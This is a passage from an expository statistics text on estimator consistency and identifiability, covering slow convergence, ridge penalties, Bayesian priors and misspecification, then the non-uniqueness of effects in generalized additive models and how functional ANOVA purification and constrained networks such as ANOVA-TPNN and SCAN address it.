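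The proof starts with any small open neighbourhood of $\theta_0$. Because the parameter space is compact and $Q_0$ is continuous, $Q_0$ has a maximum outside the neighbourhood. Because $\theta_0$ is the unique maximizer of $Q_0$, that maximum is below $Q_0(\theta_0)$ by some $\varepsilon > 0$. With probability tending to 1, $Q_n$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $Q_0$ everywhere. Then $Q_n$ is higher at $\theta_0$ than at any point outside the neighbourhood, so $\hat\theta_n$ must be inside.

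If the parameter space isn't compact, an estimator can fail to converge to the true parameters even when they are identified. Suppose that $Y$ is normal with variance 1 and mean $\theta/(1 + \theta^2)$, where $\theta \geq 0$, and that the true $\theta$ is 0. No other value gives a mean of zero. But the mean also approaches zero as $\theta$ grows, and a sample mean of 0.001 fits $\theta = 1000$ exactly as well as $\theta = 0.001$. An estimator that picks the larger value will go to infinity as the sample grows. If we know that $\theta$ is at most 10, the parameter space is compact and the problem disappears. Newey and McFadden note that researchers often ignore compactness in practice, which is safe only for estimators whose objective can't rise too much at extreme parameter values.

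Uniform convergence can fail in a mixture model. In a mixture of two groups with unknown centres and spreads, if one group's centre lies exactly on an observation and its spread shrinks towards zero, the density at that observation grows without limit. The other group keeps the density above zero at the remaining observations, so the likelihood of every sample is unbounded, even though the average log-likelihood converges at any fixed parameter values. A positive lower limit on the spreads keeps the likelihood bounded.

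The theorem applies only to the global maximum of $Q_n$, not to every point where its slope is zero. Newey and McFadden's example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Even in large samples, the slope of its likelihood is zero at many values of the centre, only one of which is the global maximum. An optimiser that stops at any of the others has not calculated the estimator that the theorem covers, so Newey and McFadden recommend trying several starting values and keeping the result with the highest $Q_n$.

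### How identifiability gives a unique maximum

For maximum likelihood with independent observations from the same distribution, identifiability supplies the first condition. The gap between the expected log-likelihoods at $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ is

$$Q_0(\theta_0) - Q_0(\theta) = E_{\theta_0}\!\left[\log \frac{f_{\theta_0}(Y)}{f_\theta(Y)}\right],$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P_{\theta_0}$ to $P_\theta$, a measure of how different the two distributions are. To see that it is positive, write it as $E_{\theta_0}[-\log R]$ with $R = f_\theta(Y)/f_{\theta_0}(Y)$. Since $-\log$ is strictly convex, Jensen's inequality gives

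$$E_{\theta_0}[-\log R] > -\log E_{\theta_0}[R] \ge 0$$

unless $R$ is constant. The last step holds because the average of $R$ under $\theta_0$ is the integral of $f_\theta$ over the values that $Y$ can take, which is at most 1. If $\theta_0$ is identifiable, no other $\theta$ gives the same density, so every other $\theta$ has a strictly lower expected log-likelihood. (The expectations also have to be finite.)

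For a patient who takes 2 units of each drug in the tablet, with noise of variance 1, the divergence is $2(b_1 + b_2 - 3)^2$. It is 2 at $(3, 1)$ and zero at both $(0, 3)$ and $(100, -97)$. Every point on the line $b_1 + b_2 = 3$ therefore maximizes the expected log-likelihood, so the maximum is not unique and the theorem does not apply.

Other estimators may need more than identifiability because they use only part of the distribution. Least squares uses only the average of $Y$ at each value of the inputs. If a drug made blood pressure more variable without changing its average, we could work out the size of this effect from the distribution, but not by least squares.

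### Identifiable parameters that nobody can estimate

Identifiability isn't sufficient in general because later observations may add too little information. Bekker and Wansbeek (2001), in *The Classical Simultaneous Equations Model*, describe an example that Gabrielsen published in 1978. An instrument takes readings

$$Y_i = b\,r^i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n,$$

where $r$ is known, $b$ is unknown, and the errors are independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2$. Take $r = 1/2$, so that the signal halves from one reading to the next. Different values of $b$ give different averages even for the first reading, so $b$ is identifiable. The variance of its least-squares estimate is

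$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n r^{2i}} = \frac{\sigma^2(1 - r^2)}{r^2(1 - r^{2n})}.$$

The variance is $4\sigma^2$ with one reading, $3.2\sigma^2$ with two and about $3.05\sigma^2$ with three, and then levels off at $3\sigma^2$. Nearly all the information is in the first few readings, because the signal in later ones is very small compared with the noise.

No other estimator avoids this. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and we know that $b$ is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The best rule compares the weighted sum $\sum r^i Y_i$ with a threshold. Even with infinitely many readings, this sum has a mean of 0 or 1/3, depending on $b$, and a variance of 1/3, so the best rule picks the wrong value about 39% of the time. If a consistent estimator existed, we could use it to pick the right value almost every time, given enough readings.

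The first condition of the consistency theorem fails here. The average squared error tends to $\sigma^2$ for every value of $b$, since the signal affects only a vanishing share of the readings. $Q_0$ is therefore constant in $b$, even though $b$ is identifiable. The Kullback–Leibler argument doesn't apply because it requires all observations to have the same distribution.

Wu (1981), in *Asymptotic Theory of Nonlinear Least Squares Estimation*, gives a condition that any regression model must satisfy for a consistent estimator to exist. The squared differences between the predictions of any wrong parameter value and the true averages, summed over the observations, must grow without limit as the sample grows. This sum is zero for two equivalent parameterisations of the tablet. It never exceeds $(b - b')^2/3$ in Gabrielsen's example, where $b'$ is the wrong value. It grows in proportion to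 the sample size in an ordinary regression where the inputs keep varying separately.

Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, call Gabrielsen's case pathological and treat identifiability and the existence of a consistent estimator as equivalent in most practical cases. Seifert and Deistler (1978), in *Identifiability and Consistent Estimability in Econometric Models*, give conditions under which the two are equivalent for almost all parameter values. But Hennig (2023), in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations*, shows that the exceptions include some ordinary situations. The main one is

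$$X_i = \mu + Z + E_i,$$

where $Z$ is a normal disturbance drawn once and shared by all the observations, and the $E_i$ are independent normal errors.

If we repeatedly weigh a parcel of weight $\mu$ on a scale whose zero is off by $Z$, every reading contains the same $Z$. When $Z$ and the individual reading errors $E_i$ each have a standard deviation of 1 gram, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.01 grams after 10,000 weighings, but the average is off by about a gram. The variance of $Z$ is identifiable by the formal definition, since it equals the covariance between any two readings. But Hennig proves that neither this variance nor $\mu$ has a consistent estimator. From one scale's readings, we can't even distinguish a large variance of $Z$ from a small one.

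A similar problem arises when researchers combine a few large studies, each with its own random deviation from an overall mean. Hennig shows that if the number of studies stays fixed while each one grows, we can consistently estimate the variation within studies, but not the overall mean or the variation between studies. More scales or more studies would help, because each brings a new draw of $Z$. Dufour and Hsiao's rule of thumb is therefore reasonable when observations are independent repetitions of the same experiment, but risky when they share a disturbance or come from a signal that dies out.

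### Slow convergence

A consistent estimator can also converge so slowly that the guarantee has little practical value. Suppose $Y$ is normal with mean $t^3$ and variance 1, and the true $t$ is 0. Every $t$ gives a different mean, so $t$ is identifiable, but the Fisher information, $9t^4$, is zero at the true value. (Rothenberg's theorem doesn't apply because $t = 0$ is not a regular point.) The maximum likelihood estimate is the cube root of the sample mean. The sample mean has a standard error of $n^{-1/2}$, so the error in $t$ is of order $n^{-1/6}$. Halving the error takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times in an ordinary problem.

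*Likelihood-based inference with singular information matrix* (Rotnitzky, Cox and colleagues, 2000) shows that, for a single parameter, the error is of order $n^{-1/(2s)}$ if the first $s - 1$ derivatives of the log-density are always zero at the true value and the next one isn't. Ordinary models have $s = 1$, and the cubic example has $s = 3$. For odd $s$, the paper also shows that no estimator has a better rate and that twice the drop in log-likelihood keeps its chi-squared distribution. The threshold of 1.92 from the profile likelihood therefore still gives a valid interval, though it may be very wide.

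Mixtures with too many groups cause the same problem. Suppose the population is a single group, normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but we fit two equal-sized groups centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each with variance 1. The fitted population has variance $1 + \mu^2$, so when the estimate of $\mu$ is near zero, it is approximately $\sqrt{s^2 - 1}$, where $s^2$ is the sample variance, or zero if $s^2 \leq 1$. The sample variance has an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the error in the estimate of $\mu$ is of order $n^{-1/4}$. The table shows the error in each estimate when the sample mean or variance is one standard error too high.

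| Observations | Ordinary mean | $\mu$ in the overfitted mixture | $t$ in the cubic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

With 10,000 observations, an analyst could easily report two groups whose centres are 0.24 apart when there is only one group.

Rotnitzky and colleagues give the example of a survey in which the chance that people answer may depend on the value they would report. The values are normally distributed, and a parameter $\alpha$ measures how strongly the chance of a response depends on them. When $\alpha$ is zero, a small change in $\alpha$ affects the observed answers in the same way as a small change in the population mean, so the information matrix is singular. Selective response also changes the variance of the answers by an amount proportional to $\alpha^2$. If the population variance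 is known, this change gives the size of $\alpha$ with an error of order $n^{-1/4}$. But when $\alpha$ is close enough to zero, its estimated sign is no more accurate than a random guess, so a researcher may know roughly how much to correct the average answer but not in which direction.

If the variance is unknown, the only remaining evidence is the skewness of the answers, and the error is of order $n^{-1/6}$. The estimate then depends heavily on the assumption of normality, because the model attributes any skewness in the population itself to selective response.

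### What converges without identifiability

When the parameters aren't identifiable, we can often still estimate identifiable combinations of them. According to Dufour and Hsiao, a weighted sum $c^\top b$ of the coefficients in a linear regression with design matrix $X$ is identifiable if and only if $c = X^\top X d$ for some vector $d$. In the tablet example, every entry of $X^\top X$ is the same, so $c$ must be a multiple of $(1, 1)$, and again only the sum of the coefficients is identifiable.

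As more observations arrive, some combinations may converge while others don't. Wu (1980), in *Characterizing the Consistent Directions of Least Squares Estimates*, works out which ones from the sequence of inputs. Suppose that a manufacturer is correcting an imbalance in its tablets, so that patient $i$ gets 1 unit of the first drug and $1 + (1/2)^i$ of the second. The regression becomes

$$Y_i = (b_1 + b_2) + b_2\,(1/2)^i + \varepsilon_i.$$

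The doses are never exactly equal, so both coefficients are identifiable with two or more patients. The estimate of their sum converges at the usual rate. But $b_2$ behaves like $b$ in Gabrielsen's example, and the variance of its estimate tends to three times the noise variance.

An estimator can also converge to the whole set of equivalent parameterisations. Let $C$ be the set of all parameterisations that imply the true distribution. The estimator converges to $C$ if the distance from $\hat\theta_n$ to the nearest member of $C$ tends to zero. The earlier proof carries over if we draw the neighbourhood around all of $C$, since $Q_0$ is equally high throughout $C$ and lower everywhere else. Redner (1981), in *Note on the Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate for Nonidentifiable Distributions*, extended Wald's theorem to this kind of convergence and applied it to mixtures and to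 clustering with an unknown number of clusters.

Mathematicians call this convergence in a quotient space, where each set of equivalent parameterisations counts as a single point. In the earlier mixture, the estimated centres therefore converge to the unordered pair $\{0, 10\}$. For the tablet, if we keep the coefficients within known bounds, the estimates approach the line $b_1 + b_2 = 3$, but their position along it can vary from one sample to the next.

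The set of parameters that give the true density is more complicated when a mixture has too many groups. If we fit two groups with free centres and a free weight to a population with one group centred at 0, the weight is arbitrary when both centres are 0, and a group's centre is arbitrary when its weight is 0. The estimated density can still converge to the true one, but we can learn little about the population from the parameters. *Mixtures of Distributions* (Li and Sedransk, 1988) uses a quotient space to test for a single group against a mixture without having to interpret the separate parameters.

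### Penalties and priors

Many analysts deal with a ridge in the likelihood by adding a penalty. Ridge regression minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (Y_i - b_1X_{i1} - b_2X_{i2})^2 + \lambda\,(b_1^2 + b_2^2),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that controls the strength of the penalty. For any $\lambda$ above zero, there is a unique solution. When the two inputs are equal, the data fix only the sum, and the penalty is smallest when the coefficients share it equally. In a large sample of patients taking 2 units of each drug, the solution is about $(1.33, 1.33)$ for $\lambda = 1$ and $(1.498, 1.498)$ for $\lambda = 0.01$. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, it tends to $(1.5, 1.5)$.

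This limit would be the same if the true coefficients were $(0, 3)$ or $(100, -97)$. If we repeated the study with new patients, we would also get almost the same estimates, and the spread between repetitions would shrink as the studies grew. So a stable estimate isn't evidence that the data determine a parameter.

The limit even depends on the units. If we record the first drug in half-units, its coefficient halves, and the same effect incurs only a quarter of the penalty. In the original units, the limit is then $(2.4, 0.6)$. Dufour and Hsiao point out more generally that, in least squares with collinear inputs, each way of choosing one solution from the many corresponds to a different identifying restriction on the coefficients. Software can impose such a restriction without an explicit penalty. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the coefficients in the direction that most reduces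 the error, ends at $(1.5, 1.5)$ if it starts from $(0, 0)$ and at $(2, 1)$ if it starts from $(1, 0)$.

A Bayesian analysis describes the uncertainty better, but it doesn't supply the missing information either. Suppose that our prior for each coefficient is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, independently. Let $s = b_1 + b_2$ and $d = b_1 - b_2$. The likelihood depends only on $s$, so Bayes' rule gives

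$$p(s, d \mid \text{data}) = p(s \mid \text{data})\,p(d \mid s).$$

The second factor comes entirely from the prior. With unlimited data, $s$ converges to 3, while $d$ keeps its prior distribution, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. The 95% interval for $b_1$ was $-3.9$ to 3.9 before the study. It narrows to about $-1.3$ to 4.3, and adding more patients doesn't narrow it further.

The posterior for $b_1$ therefore differs from its prior even though $b_1$ isn't identifiable. Learning the sum shifts our beliefs about each coefficient, but we learn nothing about how to divide the sum between them. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, examine the long-running debate about whether data can update non-identifiable parameters.

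Statisticians disagree about whether non-identifiability is a problem in Bayesian inference. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014), a discussion for users of the statistical software Stan, calls a Bayesian model identified, in the broadest sense, if its posterior is proper, that is, if its total probability is finite. A proper prior guarantees this. Dufour and Hsiao argue that the data are informative about a parameter only if it is identifiable in the classical sense. *Identifiability of structural characteristics* (2018) likewise argues that non-identifiability is still a problem for Bayesians who want to interpret the parameters.

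The objection matters most when the prior is narrow. Suppose an analyst is confident that the second drug is inert and gives $b_2$ a prior standard deviation of 0.1, leaving the other prior unchanged. With unlimited data, the 95% interval for $b_1$ runs from about 2.8 to 3.2. The prior has almost the same effect as assuming that $b_2 = 0$, and it misleads in the same way if the true parameters are $(0, 3)$. If the analyst's confidence comes from an earlier trial of the second drug alone, the narrow prior is justified, but that trial then provides the information that separates the two drugs' effects.

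### When the model is wrong

So far, we have assumed that some parameterisation in $\Theta$ generated the data. If none did, there is no true $\theta$ to converge to, but the estimator may still converge. Let $h$ be the true density. Under suitable conditions, as White showed in 1982, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the value $\theta^*$ that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

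$$E_h\!\left[\log \frac{h(Y)}{f_\theta(Y)}\right].$$

This is the pseudo-true value, which gives the distribution closest to the truth by this measure. *On the role of parametrization in models with a misspecified nuisance component* (2024) traces the study of such limits back to work by Cox, who also derived the variance of the estimate under the wrong model. Using that variance corrects the error bars, but the estimate remains centred on $\theta^*$.

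Some mistakes in a model are harmless. Least squares still gives consistent coefficients in a correctly specified linear equation when the noise isn't normal, for example. If the equation itself is wrong, an estimator can converge to an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose that a patient's fall in blood pressure is $x_1^2$ plus noise, where $x_1$ is the dose of one drug, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second drug does nothing, but doctors prescribe more of it to patients on high doses of the first, so that its dose is $x_2 = 1 + x_1^2 + u$. Here $u$ is independent scatter with a standard deviation of about 0.075. An analyst fits

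$$Y = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \varepsilon.$$

The two doses are not collinear, so both coefficients are identifiable. As the sample grows, both estimates converge to 0.5, because a straight line in $x_1$ can't reproduce the curve and $x_2$, which contains $x_1^2$, partly makes up for this. The analyst would conclude, with tiny standard errors, that an extra unit of the inert drug lowers blood pressure by half a unit.

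The analyst can detect this error from the data, unlike the ambiguity in the tablet example. A plot of the model's residuals against $x_1$ would show a curve, and if the analyst added an $x_1^2$ term, the estimate of $b_2$ would converge to zero.

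## Why can additive models with the same predictions give contradictory explanations?

The analyst at the end of the previous section went wrong by fitting a straight line where the truth was a curve. A generalized additive model avoids this mistake by giving every input a curve of its own. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_p$, it has the form

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p),$$

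where $f(x)$ is the average outcome or, for yes-or-no outcomes, usually its log-odds. The curves $f_j$ are the model's shape functions, and one reads the model by plotting them one at a time. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe how statisticians first built shape functions from smooth splines and later from small decision trees. A neural additive model uses a separate neural network for each shape function and trains all the networks together.

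This form assumes that changing one input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Modellers often relax the assumption by adding pairwise interactions, which are surfaces that depend on two inputs at once. With two inputs, the model becomes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2),$$

and the one-input curves $f_1$ and $f_2$ are its main effects.

People draw conclusions from these curves. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) mentions an additive model of pneumonia patients in which those with asthma were unexpectedly less likely to die. Before acting on such a finding, people need to know whether another model with the same predictions could have shown the opposite.

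### How effects move between terms

The data constrain only the sum of the terms. Zhang and colleagues point out that we can add a constant to $f_1$ and subtract it from $f_2$ without changing any prediction. The curves keep their shapes, so the shift misleads only someone who reads a curve's height, for example to decide whether a blood pressure of 150 puts a patient above or below average risk. The usual fix is to make every shape function average zero and add the leftover constant to $\beta_0$.

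Interactions allow much more freedom. Since $f_{12}$ can be any function of the two inputs, it can contain a part that depends only on $x_1$, and we can move any such part between $f_1$ and $f_{12}$. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give the example

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 + 2).$$

The main effect of $x_1$ slopes upwards on the left side of the equation and downwards on the right side. The same function also equals $(x_1 + 1)(x_2 + 1) - 1$, which has no main effects. Depending on how the function is written, someone could therefore conclude that $x_1$ raises the outcome, lowers it, or has no effect on its own.

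In the tablet example, the equivalent coefficients gave different predictions for changing the two doses separately, so data from patients with unequal doses could distinguish them. Here the three formulas give the same output for every pair of inputs, so no experiment could favour one of them. For example, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by $1 + x_2$ in all three. The explanations contradict each other only when someone reads one term without the others.

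Using a simpler interaction doesn't solve the problem. The coefficients of the common regression $a + bx_1 + cx_2 + dx_1x_2$ are identifiable, but Lengerich and colleagues argue that they aren't necessarily meaningful. The coefficient $b$ is the effect of $x_1$ when $x_2$ is zero, so it depends on the zero point of the scale used for $x_2$. If $x_2$ is a temperature in degrees Celsius and $b = d = 1$, switching to Fahrenheit changes $b$ to $1 - 32/1.8$, or about $-16.8$.

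Yes-or-no inputs allow the same rewriting. Suppose a machine fails only if two faults are both present, and code each fault as 1 if present and 0 if absent. One model of this has no main effects and an interaction equal to $x_1$ AND $x_2$. But

$$(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2),$$

so another model with the same predictions has a large main effect for each fault and a negative OR interaction. In the first model, each fault looks harmless by itself. In the second, each seems to do the full damage by itself.

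### The sum-to-zero condition

The standard remedy is the functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA is short for "analysis of variance"), which writes a function as a constant plus main effects plus interactions and adds a constraint to make the components unique. We first choose a reference distribution $\mu_j$ for each input, such as its distribution in the data or a uniform one. The sum-to-zero condition then requires every component to average zero over each of its inputs while the others stay fixed. For two inputs, this means that $f_1$ and $f_2$ average zero and that

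$$\int f_{12}(x_1, x_2)\,\mu_1(dx_1) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \int f_{12}(x_1, x_2)\,\mu_2(dx_2) = 0,$$

the first for every value of $x_2$ and the second for every value of $x_1$.

Park and colleagues restate a uniqueness result that Hooker published in 2007. If two sets of components satisfy the condition and add up to the same function, then the components themselves are equal. (They may differ on inputs that have probability zero when we draw each input independently from its reference distribution.)

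With two inputs, the proof works by averaging $f$. Averaging over both inputs removes every term except $\beta_0$, so $\beta_0$ is the overall average. Averaging over $x_2$ alone gives $\beta_0 + f_1(x_1)$, which determines $f_1$. Averaging over $x_1$ alone determines $f_2$ in the same way, and whatever remains of $f$ is $f_{12}$. The calculation doesn't depend on how we originally wrote $f$.

Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, apply this to $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The result is

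$$\tfrac54 + \tfrac32\left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac32\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right) + \left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right),$$

and starting from the version with $-x_1$ gives the same components. With this reference distribution, the main effect of $x_1$ slopes upwards.

### Purifying a trained model

Lengerich and colleagues devised a way to impose such a condition on a model after training. It works on any model whose components are tables of numbers, which includes models built from decision trees. They call it "mass-moving", and for pairwise interactions it goes as follows:

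1. In each row of an interaction table, calculate the weighted average, subtract it from the row, and add it to the main effect at that row's value.
2. Do the same for each column, using the other input's main effect.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Move the average of each main effect into the intercept.

Averages are first subtracted from interactions among three or more inputs and added to terms with fewer inputs. Each subtraction is matched by an equal addition, so the predictions do not change.

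For the machine with two faults, let the rows be the values of $x_1$ and the columns the values of $x_2$, with equal weights. The interaction table for AND goes through these stages:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row averages, 0 and 0.5, move into the main effect of $x_1$, and the column averages, $-0.25$ and 0.25, move into that of $x_2$. Centring the main effect of $x_1$ then moves 0.25 into the intercept, so each fault has a main effect of $-0.25$ when absent and 0.25 when present.

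The function OR has the same main effects as AND. Its intercept is 0.75 instead of 0.25, and its interaction table has the same numbers with opposite signs. Under uniform weights, these two seemingly different kinds of interaction both contain the pattern of XOR, which is true when exactly one input is 1.

The weights can also come from the joint distribution of the inputs. The result may then differ from that of the sum-to-zero condition above, which treats the inputs as independent. Suppose that each fault is present in half the machines, but 80% of machines have both faults or neither. Treating the faults as independent still gives AND an intercept of 0.25 and an interaction of 0.25 when the faults agree and $-0.25$ when they differ. Using the joint distribution gives an intercept of 0.4, which is the actual failure rate, and an interaction of 0.1 when the faults agree and $-0.4$ when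 they differ.

One pass is enough when the weights are uniform, and in simulations with random weights the first pass moved almost all the mass. Lengerich and colleagues also state a general bound, that the remaining mass at least halves with each pass, but this is too optimistic for strongly correlated inputs. If two balanced yes-or-no inputs agree in 95% of cases, each further pass over the rows and columns removes only 19% of what is left.

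Purification changed some explanations considerably on real data. In a model of California house prices built from boosted decision trees, the original interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and the purified one did not. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, changed noticeably, even with a training method that fits the main effects before the interactions and so leaves less for purification to move. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals, because the interactions had absorbed noise that didn't appear in the original main-effect plots.

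The ambiguity can also affect research on learning algorithms. An earlier simulation study of genetic data suggested that random forests are poor at learning interactions. Lengerich and colleagues purified the five formulas that generated the study's data and found that four had interactions of the same size, though the formulas looked quite different. The main effects did vary in strength, and were three times as large in the "synergistic" formula as in the "interaction only" one.

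### Building the constraint into training

A neural network can satisfy the condition throughout training if its building blocks do. Park and colleagues designed such a network, called ANOVA-TPNN. It builds each main effect by adding up smooth steps of the form

$$\phi(x) = 1 - \sigma\!\left(\frac{x - b}{\gamma}\right) + c\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{x - b}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The training process chooses the position $b$, the width $\gamma$ and the weight of each step. If $\sigma$ averages $\eta$ over the reference distribution, setting $c = -(1 - \eta)/\eta$ makes the whole step average zero. With $\eta = 0.25$, for instance, the step goes from 1 down to $-3$. Interactions are sums of products of these steps, with one factor for each input, so they average zero over each input as well. Main effects therefore can't move into interactions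 during training.

To test stability, the researchers drew ten random training sets from each of nine benchmark data sets and compared the ten resulting estimates of every component. Their score divides the squared deviations from the average estimate by the sum of the squared estimates. It is 0 if all ten estimates are identical and 1 if they cancel out completely. On the California housing data, the scores were as follows. (A neural basis model resembles a neural additive model but shares one network among all the shape functions.)

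| Terms in the model | ANOVA-TPNN | Neural additive model | Neural basis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects only | 0.012 | 0.045 | 0.039 |
| Main effects and pairs | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.075 |

Across the nine data sets, ANOVA-TPNN had the lowest score in 17 of 18 such comparisons and predicted about as accurately as the other two.

The constraint seems to explain only part of this advantage. When Park and colleagues removed it from ANOVA-TPNN, the score on the housing data rose by a factor of 1.5 for main effects alone, whereas the neural additive model's score was nearly four times that of ANOVA-TPNN. When they imposed the constraint on the other models after training, the scores for the main effect of latitude were still 0.067 for the neural additive model and 0.104 for the neural basis model, compared with 0.006 for ANOVA-TPNN. They conclude that deep networks are themselves a source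 of instability. Purifying a model removes the arbitrary part of its explanation, but the purified curves will still vary from sample to sample if the fitted function does.

A second experiment used three synthetic functions with known components. The first had five inputs and was the sum of linear effects of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, a quadratic effect of $x_3$, and a wave-shaped function of the product $x_1x_2$, giving five main effects and one interaction. The researchers generated 15,000 noisy observations, fitted models with all main effects and pairwise interactions, and ranked the components by their average absolute size. They scored each ranking by AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen real component ranks above a randomly chosen spurious one. Guessing would score 0.5. ANOVA-TPNN scored 1.000, the neural additive model 0.330 and the neural basis model 0.522.

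Yet the three models predicted almost equally well, with typical errors of 3.48, 3.47 and 3.51. The neural additive model was the most accurate, but it ranked the components worse than chance. The comparison slightly disadvantages the unconstrained models because it ranks their components without purifying them after training. A constant left in a spurious interaction makes that interaction look important, and purification would have removed the constant.

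### Do the components converge to the truth?

Since uniqueness alone doesn't guarantee consistent estimation, several recent papers prove convergence separately. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (Park, Kong and Kim, 2025) does so for ANOVA-BART, a Bayesian model that adds up many small decision trees. Each tree splits once on each of its inputs, and its leaf values are set so that its output averages zero. For example, if 75% of the data lie below a split, the value above the split is $-3$ times the value below.

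Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, prove posterior consistency for a Bayesian model related to ANOVA-TPNN. As the sample size $n$ grows, the posterior distribution concentrates around the true function and around each of its true components. If the components have bounded slopes and no interaction involves more than two inputs, the error shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data. The result for separate components requires the joint density of the inputs to stay within fixed multiples of what it would be if they were independent. This excludes inputs that are equal or tied together by an exact formula.

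SCAN, from November 2026, handles interactions among more than two inputs. Most earlier networks stop at pairs because the number of possible interactions grows quickly, but SCAN learns during training which inputs to combine. It imposes the sum-to-zero condition only after training, by calculating the components with the kind of averaging used in the uniqueness proof. Park and colleagues show that its least-squares estimate converges to the true function at about the same rate as ANOVA-BART's. If we then keep only the components above a suitable, slowly shrinking threshold, the probability of selecting exactly the true ones tends to 1.

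They note that the selection proof uses only the rate of convergence, so it applies to any estimator that learns the whole function $f$ at that rate. Once we fix a reference distribution, the components are averages and differences of $f$, so a good enough estimate of $f$ gives good estimates of the components.

On the first of three synthetic functions, which had 50 inputs, 40 of them pure noise, SCAN had an AUROC of 0.983 for main effects, 0.927 for pairs and 0.937 for triples. ANOVA-TPNN had 0.949 for main effects and 0.893 for pairs, and was not applied to triples.

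The theorem assumes that training finds the exact least-squares solution, which gradient descent may not do, and that the number of inputs stays fixed while the sample grows. In Park and colleagues' main application, SCAN used the activity of 12,502 genes to predict how breast cancer patients respond to chemotherapy. It selected 61 components involving 53 genes, using data from 306 patients. The theorem's guarantee is for very large samples, so it gives little assurance that these are the right genes.

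### What depends on the reference distribution

The sum-to-zero condition selects one description of a function by convention, and a different reference distribution leads to a different description. Suppose that the two faults are independent but each is now present in 90% of machines. Averaging as before gives

$$(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) = 0.81 + 0.9(x_1 - 0.9) + 0.9(x_2 - 0.9) + (x_1 - 0.9)(x_2 - 0.9).$$

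For OR, the intercept is 0.99, both main effects have slope 0.1, and the interaction changes sign. AND and OR no longer have the same main effects.

| Function | How often each input is 1 | Slope of each main effect | Share of variance due to the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| OR | 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| AND | 90% | 0.9 | 5% |
| OR | 90% | 0.1 | 82% |

The slope is the average change in the output when we switch on one input and draw the other from its reference distribution. For AND, the slope is how often the other fault is present. Two factories with identical machines but different fault rates would plot different curves, and each curve would be correct for its own factory. The function and the reference distribution together determine the curves, so a published shape function should come with its reference distribution.

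Lengerich and colleagues argue that the right choice is the true distribution of the inputs, but add that this is rarely known. They tried a uniform distribution, the observed distribution and a mixture of the two. In the intensive care model, the choice changed the shape of the purified curve for blood urea nitrogen near a value of 50.

Treating dependent inputs as independent causes another problem. An independent reference distribution gives weight to combinations such as a house at the latitude of Los Angeles and the longitude of San Francisco, which would be in the sea. The purified curves therefore depend partly on what the model predicts where there are no data.

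Whether two inputs interact can depend on the scale of the outcome. The product $x_1x_2$ contains an interaction, but its logarithm, $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, does not. Lengerich and colleagues confirmed that their algorithm finds no interaction when the outcome is the logarithm.

Even a unique curve may not be causal. The lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma could remain after purification, because it may reflect the model's predictions and not just how we divide them into terms. If hospitals gave those patients faster and more intensive care, the curve would describe the records correctly. But a doctor who concluded from it that asthma protects people, and held back treatment, could do great harm.

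The sum-to-zero constraint also doesn't determine which functions to use when several fit the data almost equally well. Park and colleagues trained ANOVA-TPNN to classify photographs of faces as male or female, using attributes such as "no beard" and "wearing lipstick" that another network had extracted. In one fitted model, both attributes made a prediction of "male" more likely. When they forced the curves for these and several other attributes to slope in the expected direction, accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.4%. Both models satisfied the constraint. Zhang and colleagues warn that such constraints don't remove the ambiguity caused by concurvity, which occurs when a function of one input can be approximated by a sum of functions of the others.

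## Can the data tell which of several related inputs matters?

Concurvity is the nonlinear version of an older problem, collinearity, in which one input is close to a weighted sum of the others. The tablet, with its two equal doses, was the extreme case of collinearity. Inputs in real data are seldom exactly equal, but they are often close. The coefficients are then identifiable, but estimating them well may take a very large sample.

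### Correlated inputs in a linear regression

Suppose that doctors now prescribe the two drugs separately, but patients who take more of one usually take more of the other. If $r$ is the correlation between the doses, the least-squares estimate of $b_1$ has variance

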